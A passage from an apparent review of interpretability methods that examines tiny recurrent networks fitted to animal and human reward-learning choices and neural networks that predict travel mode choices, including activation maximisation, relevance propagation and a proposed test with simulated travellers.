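The perfect recall for buckets is limited evidence, because about half of the decisions that activated the bucket entries involved a different bucket. The training also rewarded the autoencoder for predicting the network's moves, which favours entries that match buckets. The individual entries are more persuasive. One was active when the network opened a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time, as expected from a first guess at the rule. Tan and colleagues did not switch this entry off, so it is unknown whether the network needs it to test a rule.

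### Very small networks fitted to choices

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks on the choices of animals and people in tasks where rewards depend on past experience. The networks were so small that the researchers could describe every unit instead of searching a large network for meaningful ones.

In the simplest task, a monkey chose between two options. One paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the odds switched without warning. The network received the last choice and its reward, updated its hidden units, and predicted the next choice. Each unit's new activation was a mixture of its old one and a newly calculated value $n_t$:

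$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,n_t + z_t\,h_{t-1}$

Here $z_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old activation to keep. The network calculates both $n_t$ and $z_t$ from its inputs and its previous activations. A network with two units therefore has to summarise all earlier inputs in two numbers.

Psychologists' classical models do the same with fewer adjustable constants. One common model keeps an estimated value $Q$ for each option and moves the chosen one towards the reward $r$:

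$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.2, a reward of 1 raises a value of 0.5 to 0.6. Researchers already knew what each strategy would look like, so they could use these models to name concepts, as they use labels for images.

Ji-An and colleagues compared the tiny networks with more than 30 classical models of the animals' choices. The networks predicted unseen choices better than every classical model that kept the same number of values. Two units were enough for the monkeys and for rats in a second task, while four worked best for mice in a more complicated task. For people, in three tasks with about 900 to 2,000 participants each, the best networks had 5–20 units, but networks with two to four units still beat classical models of equal size.

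The extra flexibility requires more data. A network needed 500–3,000 choices from one individual to outperform the classical models, but the human participants had made only 150–200 each. The researchers therefore trained a larger network on everyone's choices, then trained a tiny one to reproduce the larger network's predictions for one individual. For one mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. However, some of what a researcher reads from the tiny network may come from the group rather than the individual.

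### Reading a strategy from the units

With one hidden unit and two options, a single number describes the network's state, its preference:

$L = \ln\dfrac{P(\text{option 1})}{P(\text{option 2})}$

An $L$ of 0 means no preference, and an $L$ of 2 means an 88% chance of choosing option 1. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in $L$ on each trial against its current value. The plot has four curves, one for each combination of chosen option and reward or no reward.

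A simple learner with a constant learning rate gives a straight line:

$\Delta L = \alpha\,(L^* - L)$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $L^*$, the preference that repeated rewards for option 1 would eventually produce, is 2. A reward then raises $L$ by 1 if it is −2, by 0.5 if it is 0, and not at all if it is already 2. The slope of the line shows the learning rate, and the point where the change is zero shows $L^*$. Other patterns correspond to other strategies:

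| Pattern in the plot | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Unrewarded choices move the preference towards 0 | Learning the value of each option from its own rewards |
| No reward for one option has the same effect as a reward for the other | Inferring which option is currently the better one |
| A curve instead of a straight line | A learning rate that depends on the current preference |
| The curves for the two unrewarded options separate at strong preferences | A tendency to repeat choices that depends on the current preference |
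| Rewards for the two options lead to preferences of unequal strength | A bias that depends on reward |

The network fitted to one monkey mostly showed the first pattern, so the monkey seemed to learn values rather than infer which option was better. The network also showed the last three patterns, which none of the classical models included.

For two units, the researchers drew a map with one unit on each axis and arrows for the change after each experience. This revealed an unexpected rule. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option and not towards zero:

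$Q_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{chosen}} + \alpha_0\,(Q_{\text{other}} - Q_{\text{chosen}})$

If the chosen option has a value of 0.2, the other has 0.6 and $\alpha_0$ is 0.5, the chosen option's value rises to 0.4 even though the option brought no reward. A classical model with the same rate would lower it to 0.1.

Nobody can draw such a map for a network with many units, so Ji-An and colleagues approximated each change in larger networks as a weighted sum of the current preferences and read the strategy from the weights. A weighted sum can't capture curved relationships, so the description is less complete for people than for monkeys.

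### Checking the strategy

The researchers added the new rule to a classical model, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than models in which values drift towards zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is the most convincing check, because it shows that someone who knows only the written rule can make nearly the same predictions as the network, which few descriptions of image units allow.

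They also fitted networks to simulated learners with known strategies, a test similar to those with planted features. The networks predicted the learners' choices as well as the true models did, and the best network had as many units as the true model had values. As a third check, they trained a classifier to distinguish choices simulated by the tiny networks from choices simulated by classical models, then applied it to the real choices.

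The units in such a network almost certainly matter, since the prediction depends on the past only through them. The theorems about highest and lowest activations are also less of a problem, because the researcher can see the whole curve, not just its extremes. It is still uncertain whether the animal uses the same strategy, because different strategies can produce similar choices and none of these checks intervened on an animal's brain. Brain recordings can provide some independent evidence. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the errors that people and animals make, and found that the networks' activity had features previously reported in recordings from macaques.

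Tiny networks can also miss part of the strategy. In *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), 1,392 people chose between two slot machines. The measure of fit was a pseudo-R², where 0 means no better than a model without predictors. The classical model scored 0.22, a tiny recurrent network 0.31 and the best larger network 0.39, so the tiny network achieved a little over half of the larger network's improvement over the classical model. One possible reason, suggested by *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, is that single past events can affect behaviour disproportionately, in ways that a few running values do not capture.

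Not everything that a small model fails to predict is a hidden concept. In the study by Luo and colleagues, even the larger networks predicted people's choices less well when six choices remained than when one did. The researchers conclude that much of the extra variability in people's choices is random.

### What made recovery possible

The cases differ in what people could use to recognise a concept and in what the researchers changed to test it.

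| Case | Used to recognise concepts | Changed as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Known chess concepts | Engine formulas and puzzle themes | Activations along the concept direction |
| New chess concepts | Example positions and expert players | Nothing inside the network |
| Computer games | Labelled objects | Colours, rewards and positions in the game |
| Hidden rules | Rules chosen by the researchers | Nothing |
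| Proteins | Biologists' annotations | Nothing in the comparisons with annotations |
| Patient records | Diagnostic codes | Nothing |
| Reward learning | Classical models of learning | The rule in a classical model |

Only the chess study confirmed named concepts by changing hidden activations. The paper on ESMC mentions other work that steered the generation of protein sequences by changing dictionary entries, which would be a similar test.

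In every case, recovering the concepts depended on knowledge from outside the network. With the patient records, a good vocabulary was not enough, because a code can match a unit merely through related input columns. The controls with untrained networks therefore make the chess and protein results more credible.

The tiny networks gave the most complete descriptions, but the conditions were favourable. Each individual made many similar choices, and in the simplest task only four experiences were possible, so four curves described everything the network could do. When rewards varied continuously and there were four options, the researchers had to rely on the approximate weighted sums.

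## Networks that predict travel choices

Transport planners want to know how many people would use a new railway line, or leave the car at home if parking cost more. They usually rely on discrete choice models, statistical models that predict which option a person will pick from a finite set. Neural networks often predict such choices better, but it is harder to see what they have learned. Researchers in Delft have therefore borrowed several methods from work on images.

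### Utility and the logit

A discrete choice model gives every option a utility, a number for how attractive the option is to a particular traveller. As Alwosheel (2020) explains in *Trustworthy and Explainable Artificial Neural Networks for Choice Behaviour Analysis*, most such models assume that people choose the option with the highest utility. The utility of option $i$ has two parts:

$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad V_i = \sum_m \beta_m x_{im}$

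Here $x_{im}$ is the option's value for attribute $m$, such as travel time, and $\beta_m$ is the weight of that attribute. The random part $\varepsilon_i$ covers whatever the researcher has not measured. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice that keeps the mathematics simple, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

$P_i = \dfrac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$

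This is the logit, the most widely used discrete choice model. Its formula is the same as softmax, so a logit is in effect a neural network without a hidden layer.

The weights of a logit have an economic meaning. Suppose an extra minute lowers utility by 0.06 and an extra euro lowers it by 0.25. The traveller would then pay up to 0.06/0.25 = €0.24 to save a minute, a figure known as the value of time.

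Such readings require that the data determine the weights. In *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning*, van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues (2022) call a model identifiable if no two different sets of weights give the same probabilities on all data. They point out that a model without this property has no unambiguous interpretation. Networks with hidden layers lack it. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every prediction unchanged. This swap doesn't affect what the units appear to stand for, but other changes to them can.

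### Typical trips made to order

In *‘Computer says no’ is not enough*, Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2019) applied activation maximisation to travel choices. They used records of trips in London, each with the times and costs of the available modes and some details about the traveller. They removed cycling trips, which made up only 3% of the total, and trips of under two minutes. This left 77,638 trips in which the traveller drove, walked or took public transport.

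The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer on these trips. They then searched for inputs that maximised the predicted probability of one mode, with a penalty on the inputs. To avoid absurd values, they drew the starting points using the averages and spreads in the data and kept every attribute within its observed range. They made five synthetic trips for each mode.

Most of the results made sense. The favoured mode was always the fastest. Walking trips covered about 200 metres and took less than five minutes. Driving trips had several cars in the household, steady traffic and many changes on the public transport route. Those changes favour driving only because they make public transport a bad alternative. As with synthetic images for whole classes, a search that maximises the probability of one option can raise it by making the others unlikely.

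The driving trips were 13–16 km long in a straight line and took about 15 minutes, which Alwosheel and colleagues describe as realistic. But this implies 52–64 km/h across London, while the average trip in the data is 4.7 km long and would take 17 minutes by car. Each value is possible separately, but the combination is very unlikely, which is only noticeable after calculating the speed.

Alwosheel and colleagues were also surprised that the synthetic drivers had no driving licence, while the synthetic public transport users did. They then found that "driving" in these data includes car passengers and taxis, which could explain why a licence is unnecessary. But this doesn't explain why a logit model fitted to the same trips gave having a licence a clearly positive weight for driving. The search may have stopped at a local peak, or the network may have learned something strange, and it's impossible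 to tell which from the synthetic trips alone.

As a check, the researchers entered the synthetic trips into the logit model, which also gave the intended modes very high probabilities. This shows that the two models agree on extreme cases. It does not test anything the network has learned beyond the logit model, which is where new concepts would be found. The method also examines only the output units.

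### A network that recognises decision rules

People may not maximise utility at all. In *An artificial neural network based approach to investigate travellers’ decision rules*, van Cranenburgh and Alwosheel (2019) trained a network to recognise four ways of choosing. One of them is to minimise regret, where the regret of option $i$ adds up every attribute on which another option is better:

$R_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_m \max\big(0,\; \beta_m (x_{jm} - x_{im})\big)$

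Their survey asked Dutch car commuters to choose between three routes. In one question, the routes took 23, 27 and 35 minutes and cost €6, €4 and €3. If the weights are −0.25 per minute and −1 per euro, the utilities are −11.75, −10.75 and −11.75, so the middle route leads by 1. With the same weights, the regrets are 5, 2 and 5, so the middle route leads by 3. Minimising regret therefore favours compromises more strongly than maximising utility does.

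Nobody knows which rule a real person follows, so the researchers trained the network on 40,000 simulated travellers, 10,000 for each rule. Each input contained ten choices by the same traveller, because almost any rule could explain a single choice. The researchers then applied the network to the 106 people who had answered the survey.

| Rule | Simulated travellers recognised | Real travellers assigned |
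|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 55% | 22 |
| Minimise regret | 67% | 51 |
| Always take the fastest route, or always the cheapest | 99.8% | 27 |
| Choose at random | 77% | 6 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network often confused utility with regret, in 16–19% of cases in each direction.

To check the assignments, van Cranenburgh and Alwosheel fitted choice models to each group separately. The regret model fitted the 51 supposed regret minimisers far better than the utility model did, and the reverse was true for the 22 supposed utility maximisers. This check is partly circular, since the network had sorted people by the same choices that the models then fitted. The similar value of time in the two groups, at €0.24 and €0.30 per minute, is more reassuring, because it means the network probably had not just separated people who care about time from people who care about money.

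The researchers supplied the rules as output labels. The study shows that ten choices contain enough information to recognise some rules, but it does not show that a network trained only to predict choices would develop a hidden unit for regret.

### Heat maps of single predictions

In 2021, Alwosheel and colleagues used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides the score of one prediction among the inputs. They first tested it on three simulated data sets, each with 10,000 choices between three options. Every option had two attributes with random values between 0 and 1, and the researchers set the true weights. They trained a network with four hidden units on each data set.

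The table gives the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the option actually chosen. Lower values are better.

| Data set | True weights | Cross-entropy, true model | Cross-entropy, network | Relevance for the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −6 and −4 | 0.53 | 0.54 | Negative for its own attributes, positive for those of the other options |
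| A2 | 6 and 4 | 0.53 | 0.54 | The reverse |
| A3 | −6 and 0 | 0.59 | 0.61 | Close to zero for the second attribute |

The heat maps matched the known weights, which is encouraging, but the paper shows only three correctly predicted choices from each data set. The rules were also plain weighted sums, so the hidden units had no more complicated concept to learn.

The researchers then trained a network with ten hidden units on the London trips. Its cross-entropy was 0.56 on trips left out of the training, compared with 0.65 for a logit, so the network typically gave the chosen mode a probability of about 57%, and the logit about 52%. The logit had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers scored it on the same trips they had used to fit it.

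Most of the London heat maps agreed with common sense. One was for a middle-aged woman with a licence and two cars, whose probability of driving the network put at 0.99. The long travel times of the other modes had strongly positive relevance, and the cars and licence had weaker positive relevance. For a young woman who walked, the times and costs of the other modes counted in favour of walking and the distance counted against it. In a case where the three modes were almost equally likely, all the relevances were weak.

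The researchers also examined wrong predictions, where a network's flaws should be easiest to find. One traveller had walked about 3 km, although both the network and the logit model confidently predicted driving. Walking time and distance had the most negative relevance for walking, so the mistake was at least reasonable.

Two results in another case were harder to explain. Car ownership did not have the expected positive relevance for driving, and the lack of a licence had almost no relevance. Alwosheel and colleagues advise tolerating a few such results, especially when the network's prediction is uncertain. But a simpler explanation for the licence result is that the data record a missing licence as 0. An input of 0 adds nothing to any hidden unit, so LRP gives it no relevance, however much having a licence affects the network's predictions.

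### Why a short travel time counts against a mode

In these heat maps, the travel time of the chosen mode has negative relevance even when that mode is the fastest. Alwosheel and colleagues explain that a shorter time would have made the mode even more attractive. This is true, but it describes what would happen if the input changed. In the same paper, they reject sensitivity analysis because it measures this rather than what the prediction was based on.

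A more direct explanation is that inputs in this study ran from 0 to 1, so travel times were never negative, and longer times lower a mode's score. With a weight of −4, a time of 0.2 contributes −0.8 and a time of 0.9 contributes −3.6. The shorter time gets a less negative value, but no time above zero can get a positive one, because LRP in effect compares every trip with one that takes no time.

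The sign therefore depends on how the researchers code the data. In the 2019 study, inputs ran from −1 to 1. On that scale, the time of 0.2 becomes −0.6, and the same preference is expressed by a weight of −2 and a constant of −2. The total is still −0.8, but the time now contributes +1.2, so it appears in the opposite colour on the heat map. Anyone reading such a map needs to know what zero means for each attribute.

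### The proposal to look at hidden units

At the end of the 2021 paper, Alwosheel and colleagues suggest applying LRP to hidden units to reveal which concepts the network has learned. They believe this could improve understanding of the networks and "perhaps even of the latent decision-making processes of travellers". They give no procedure or example. A few keyword searches of preprints in late 2026 found no study that had used LRP this way on travel data, although such searches could easily miss a journal article or thesis.

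An earlier paper, *Discriminative conditional restricted Boltzmann machine for discrete choice and latent variable modelling* (Wong, Farooq and Bilodeau, 2017), explored the idea that hidden units might stand for traits of the decision-maker, using choices between financial products. Economists normally measure attitudes with questionnaires, which people may misunderstand or answer carelessly. The researchers instead used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network whose hidden units are either on or off, each with a probability that depends on the data. They let the hidden units take the place of attitudes and interpreted them from their weights.

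Wong and Farooq (2018) did the same for travel in *Modelling Latent Travel Behaviour Characteristics with Generative Machine Learning*. Their survey covered trips between Montreal and the north-eastern United States, including a proposed sleeper train. They compared the hidden units with a conventional model that used attitudes to safety, comfort and the environment, and reported a significant effect on how well the model fitted the choices. A better fit suggests that a hidden unit captures something useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that a name such as "cares about comfort" describes the unit correctly.

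### One prediction, two sets of concepts

An invented example shows what relevance in the hidden units could add. A traveller can go by car or by train. The car takes 0.8 hours and the train 0.5, and on some suitable scale the car costs 0.6 and the train 0.4. The network has two hidden units:

- A is the car's time minus the train's, or zero if that is negative: max(0, 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.3.
- B is the same for cost: max(0, 0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2.

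The score for the train is 4A + 3B = 1.8, and the score for the car is always 0. Softmax gives the train a probability of 0.86. Unit A, which we could name "the train is faster", carries 1.2 of the score, and unit B, "the train is cheaper", carries 0.6. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) passes these two amounts back separately:

| | Car time | Train time | Car cost | Train cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
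| Through A | 3.2 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Through B | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary LRP | 3.2 | −2.0 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 1.8 |

A second network has a single hidden unit, D = max(0, 4 × time gap + 3 × cost gap), where each gap is the car's value minus the train's. For this trip D is 1.8, so the prediction is the same. The ordinary heat map also matches the bottom row of the table. Only the hidden units differ, since the second network has no unit for speed or price, just one that means something like "the train is the better deal".

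So the Delft heat maps could not have distinguished these networks on this trip, but CRP could. The networks also make different predictions on some other trips:

| The train is | Score with A and B | Train's probability | Score with D | Train's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster by 0.3, cheaper by 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Faster by 0.3, dearer by 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
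| Slower by 0.3, cheaper by 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Slower by 0.3, dearer by 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first network uses only the train's advantages, while the second weighs them against its disadvantages. To find out which describes travellers better, a researcher needs trips on which the faster mode costs more. The first network predicts that about 77 out of 100 people offered a faster but more expensive train will take it, and the second predicts about 65. If the train in the data were always either faster and cheaper or slower and more expensive, the two networks would fit equally well, and training could produce either.

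In other cases no data can help. Suppose travellers follow an ordinary logit, with a train score of $u$ = 4 × time gap + 3 × cost gap, which can be negative. One network could calculate $u$ with two units, as max(0, $u$) − max(0, −$u$). Another could use four units, for "train faster", "car faster", "train cheaper" and "car cheaper", weighted 4, −4, 3 and −3. The two networks give the same probability for every possible trip, but only the second contains the concept "faster".

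The problem that van Cranenburgh and colleagues describe also applies to concepts. A study could correctly show that a network has a unit for "the train is faster", and that the prediction depends on it, without showing whether travellers think in those terms. The number of hidden units, the function they apply and the random starting weights can all influence how the network represents this comparison. The hidden units in the London network used a function that ranges from −1 to 1, so a single unit could represent "the train is faster" at one end of its range and "the car is faster" at the other. The examples that activate it least would then matter as much as those that activate it most.

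### How to test the proposal

Simulated choices would make it possible to check the concepts, since the researchers would know the rule. The Delft studies already contain most of the ingredients, and a test could combine them as follows:

1. Simulate travellers who follow a rule with a distinct concept in it, such as "ignore the train if it is more than 20 minutes slower than the car". Simulate others who follow a plain logit as a control. Include many trips on which the faster mode is dearer.
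2. Train perhaps 20 networks on each data set from different random starting weights, and vary the number of hidden units. Keep the networks that predict almost as well as the true rule.
3. Use CRP to find which attributes contribute to the prediction through each hidden unit, and collect the trips on which the unit is most relevant.
4. Ask people who do not know the rule to describe each unit, and score the descriptions on new trips across the unit's whole range.
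5. Set the unit to a typical value and check that the predictions change as its description implies. Removing a unit for the 20-minute limit should affect trips near or beyond the limit and leave the rest alone.
6. Repeat steps 3–5 on untrained networks and on random mixtures of the hidden units.

The proposal would pass if the planted concept turned up in most networks trained on the rule and rarely in the controls. If it turned up in only a few of the networks trained on the rule, a concept found in one network trained on real trips would mean little.

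The control with the plain logit matters because the network's hidden units are likely to look meaningful there too. "The train is faster" is a sensible name for unit A even when travellers only add up costs and times.

Regret would also be a good rule to plant, because its formula consists of terms like A and B. But the simulation would need at least three options, because with two, the difference in regret equals the difference in utility and the two rules predict the same choices.

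Data should not be an obstacle. The Delft researchers recommend at least 50 choices per weight. A network with three options, two attributes for each, four hidden units and no biases has 36 weights, so 1,800 choices would be enough by that standard. The simulated data sets of 2021 had 10,000. Step 3 is also easier than with images, since a unit with six inputs is simple enough to plot.

With real trips, researchers would have no known rule to compare a suspected concept with. They could still add the concept to a logit model and test whether it then predicts new choices better, much as the study of tiny recurrent networks did with the monkey's learning rule. An improvement would show that the concept is useful for predicting travellers' choices, not only that one network contains it.

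### Networks with economics built in

Most choice modellers design a network so that some of its inner quantities have a meaning from the start, instead of searching for meaning in a finished network. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise several of these designs in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*. L-MNL, from 2020, calculates the utility of an option by adding an ordinary weighted sum of some variables to the output of a neural network that receives the rest. TasteNet, from 2022, keeps the logit formula but uses a network to calculate the weights for each person, so that the value of time can vary with age or income.

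*RUM-NN* (Bagheri, Ghasri and Barlow, 2025) built the whole theory of utility into the network's layers. One layer calculates the utility of each option, another adds random numbers to represent $\varepsilon$, and a third finds the option with the highest total. The network repeats this with many random draws and averages the results to get the probabilities, so the random parts don't have to follow the Gumbel distribution. With a linear utility and that distribution, the network matched the logit. More flexible versions did better on the London trips and on a Swiss data set.

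| Design | What has a meaning from the start | What remains unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| L-MNL | The weights in the ordinary sum | The units that calculate the other term |
| TasteNet | Each person's weights for time, cost and so on | The units that calculate those weights |
| RUM-NN, linear | The utility of each option and every weight | Nothing |
| RUM-NN, non-linear | The utility of each option | The hidden units that calculate it |

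Except in the linear case, the built-in structure gives meaning to the combined output of a group of hidden units, but not to the individual units. The 2021 proposal would still apply to those units, and might be easier to carry out because each group has a narrower function. In TasteNet, for example, a unit can affect the choice only by changing how much a person minds time, cost or another attribute.

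Yun and colleagues add a learned map of how the attributes depend on one another, which the other designs lack. If income affects car ownership, a simulated rise in income also changes the number of cars before the model recalculates the choice. This addresses the weakness seen in the synthetic London trips, where the search could change distance and travel time independently. The model predicted about as well as a logit model and standard machine learning methods. However, its map is learned from observed data, so its reliability depends on the assumptions used to infer directions of influence from correlations.

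The logit model's linear form can also be relaxed without a neural network. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions*, replaced each weight with a curve that shows how an attribute's effect changes with its value. They built the curves by gradient boosting, which adds many small corrections one after another, and could constrain them so that a longer or more expensive trip never becomes more attractive. They tested four kinds of curve in each of nine types of choice model, and the versions with curves predicted new choices better than the linear ones in 35 of 36 comparisons.

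This gives researchers less practical reason to search hidden units. If travellers start to mind a delay only after 20 minutes, a researcher could see that threshold directly in the curve for travel time. Searching hidden units is more useful when a concept combines several attributes. Salvadé and Hillel say their method can also learn combinations of two attributes, but they don't demonstrate this in the study.

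One recent design gives every hidden unit a formula. In *Fully Data-driven but Interpretable Human Behavioural Modelling with Differentiable Discrete Choice Model*, Makinoshima, Mitomi and colleagues (2024) take the logarithm of each input, form weighted sums, and then undo the logarithm. Because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers, each hidden unit becomes a product of powers:

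$z_j = \prod_i x_i^{w_{ij}}$

For example, a unit with weights of 1 for time and −1 for cost computes time divided by cost. The utility of each option is a weighted sum of these products. The researchers can round the powers to whole numbers to keep the formulas short.

They tested the method on simulated choices with known utilities. In the simplest case, the true utility of the first of three options was $2x_1 - x_2$, and the network found $1.04x_1 - 1.40x_2 + 0.52$. Only differences between the options' utilities affect a choice, and these matched more closely. For the first two options, the true difference was $3x_1 - 3x_2$, and the network's was about $2.5x_1 - 2.4x_2 - 0.2$. The network also found the right terms and signs when the true utilities contained squares and products, though the coefficients were less accurate. These are among the few results in which hidden units of a choice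 network match a known answer.

Makinoshima and colleagues also trained the network on 7,236 Swiss choices between car, train and a proposed high-speed line. It correctly predicted 67.6% of 1,800 choices left out of the training, compared with 64.3% for a model designed by experts. Its most influential terms included the new line's travel time multiplied by the train's cost and divided by the car's cost. This formula is exact, but it is hard to match to a concept. They connect another term, the car's time divided by its cost, to the value of time. That link is loose, because the value of time is a ratio of weights, not of a trip's time to its cost.

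Their last simulation had no utilities. The choice depended only on whether each of two attributes was above or below 5, which gives four combinations and four options. The network predicted 99.7% of new choices correctly, using smooth formulas with terms such as $x_1^2 x_2$. The researchers present this as evidence that the method can cope with behaviour that doesn't follow utility theory. The result also shows the risk of reading decision processes from such formulas, because the simulated travellers only checked two thresholds, and nobody could have learned that from the terms in the hidden units.
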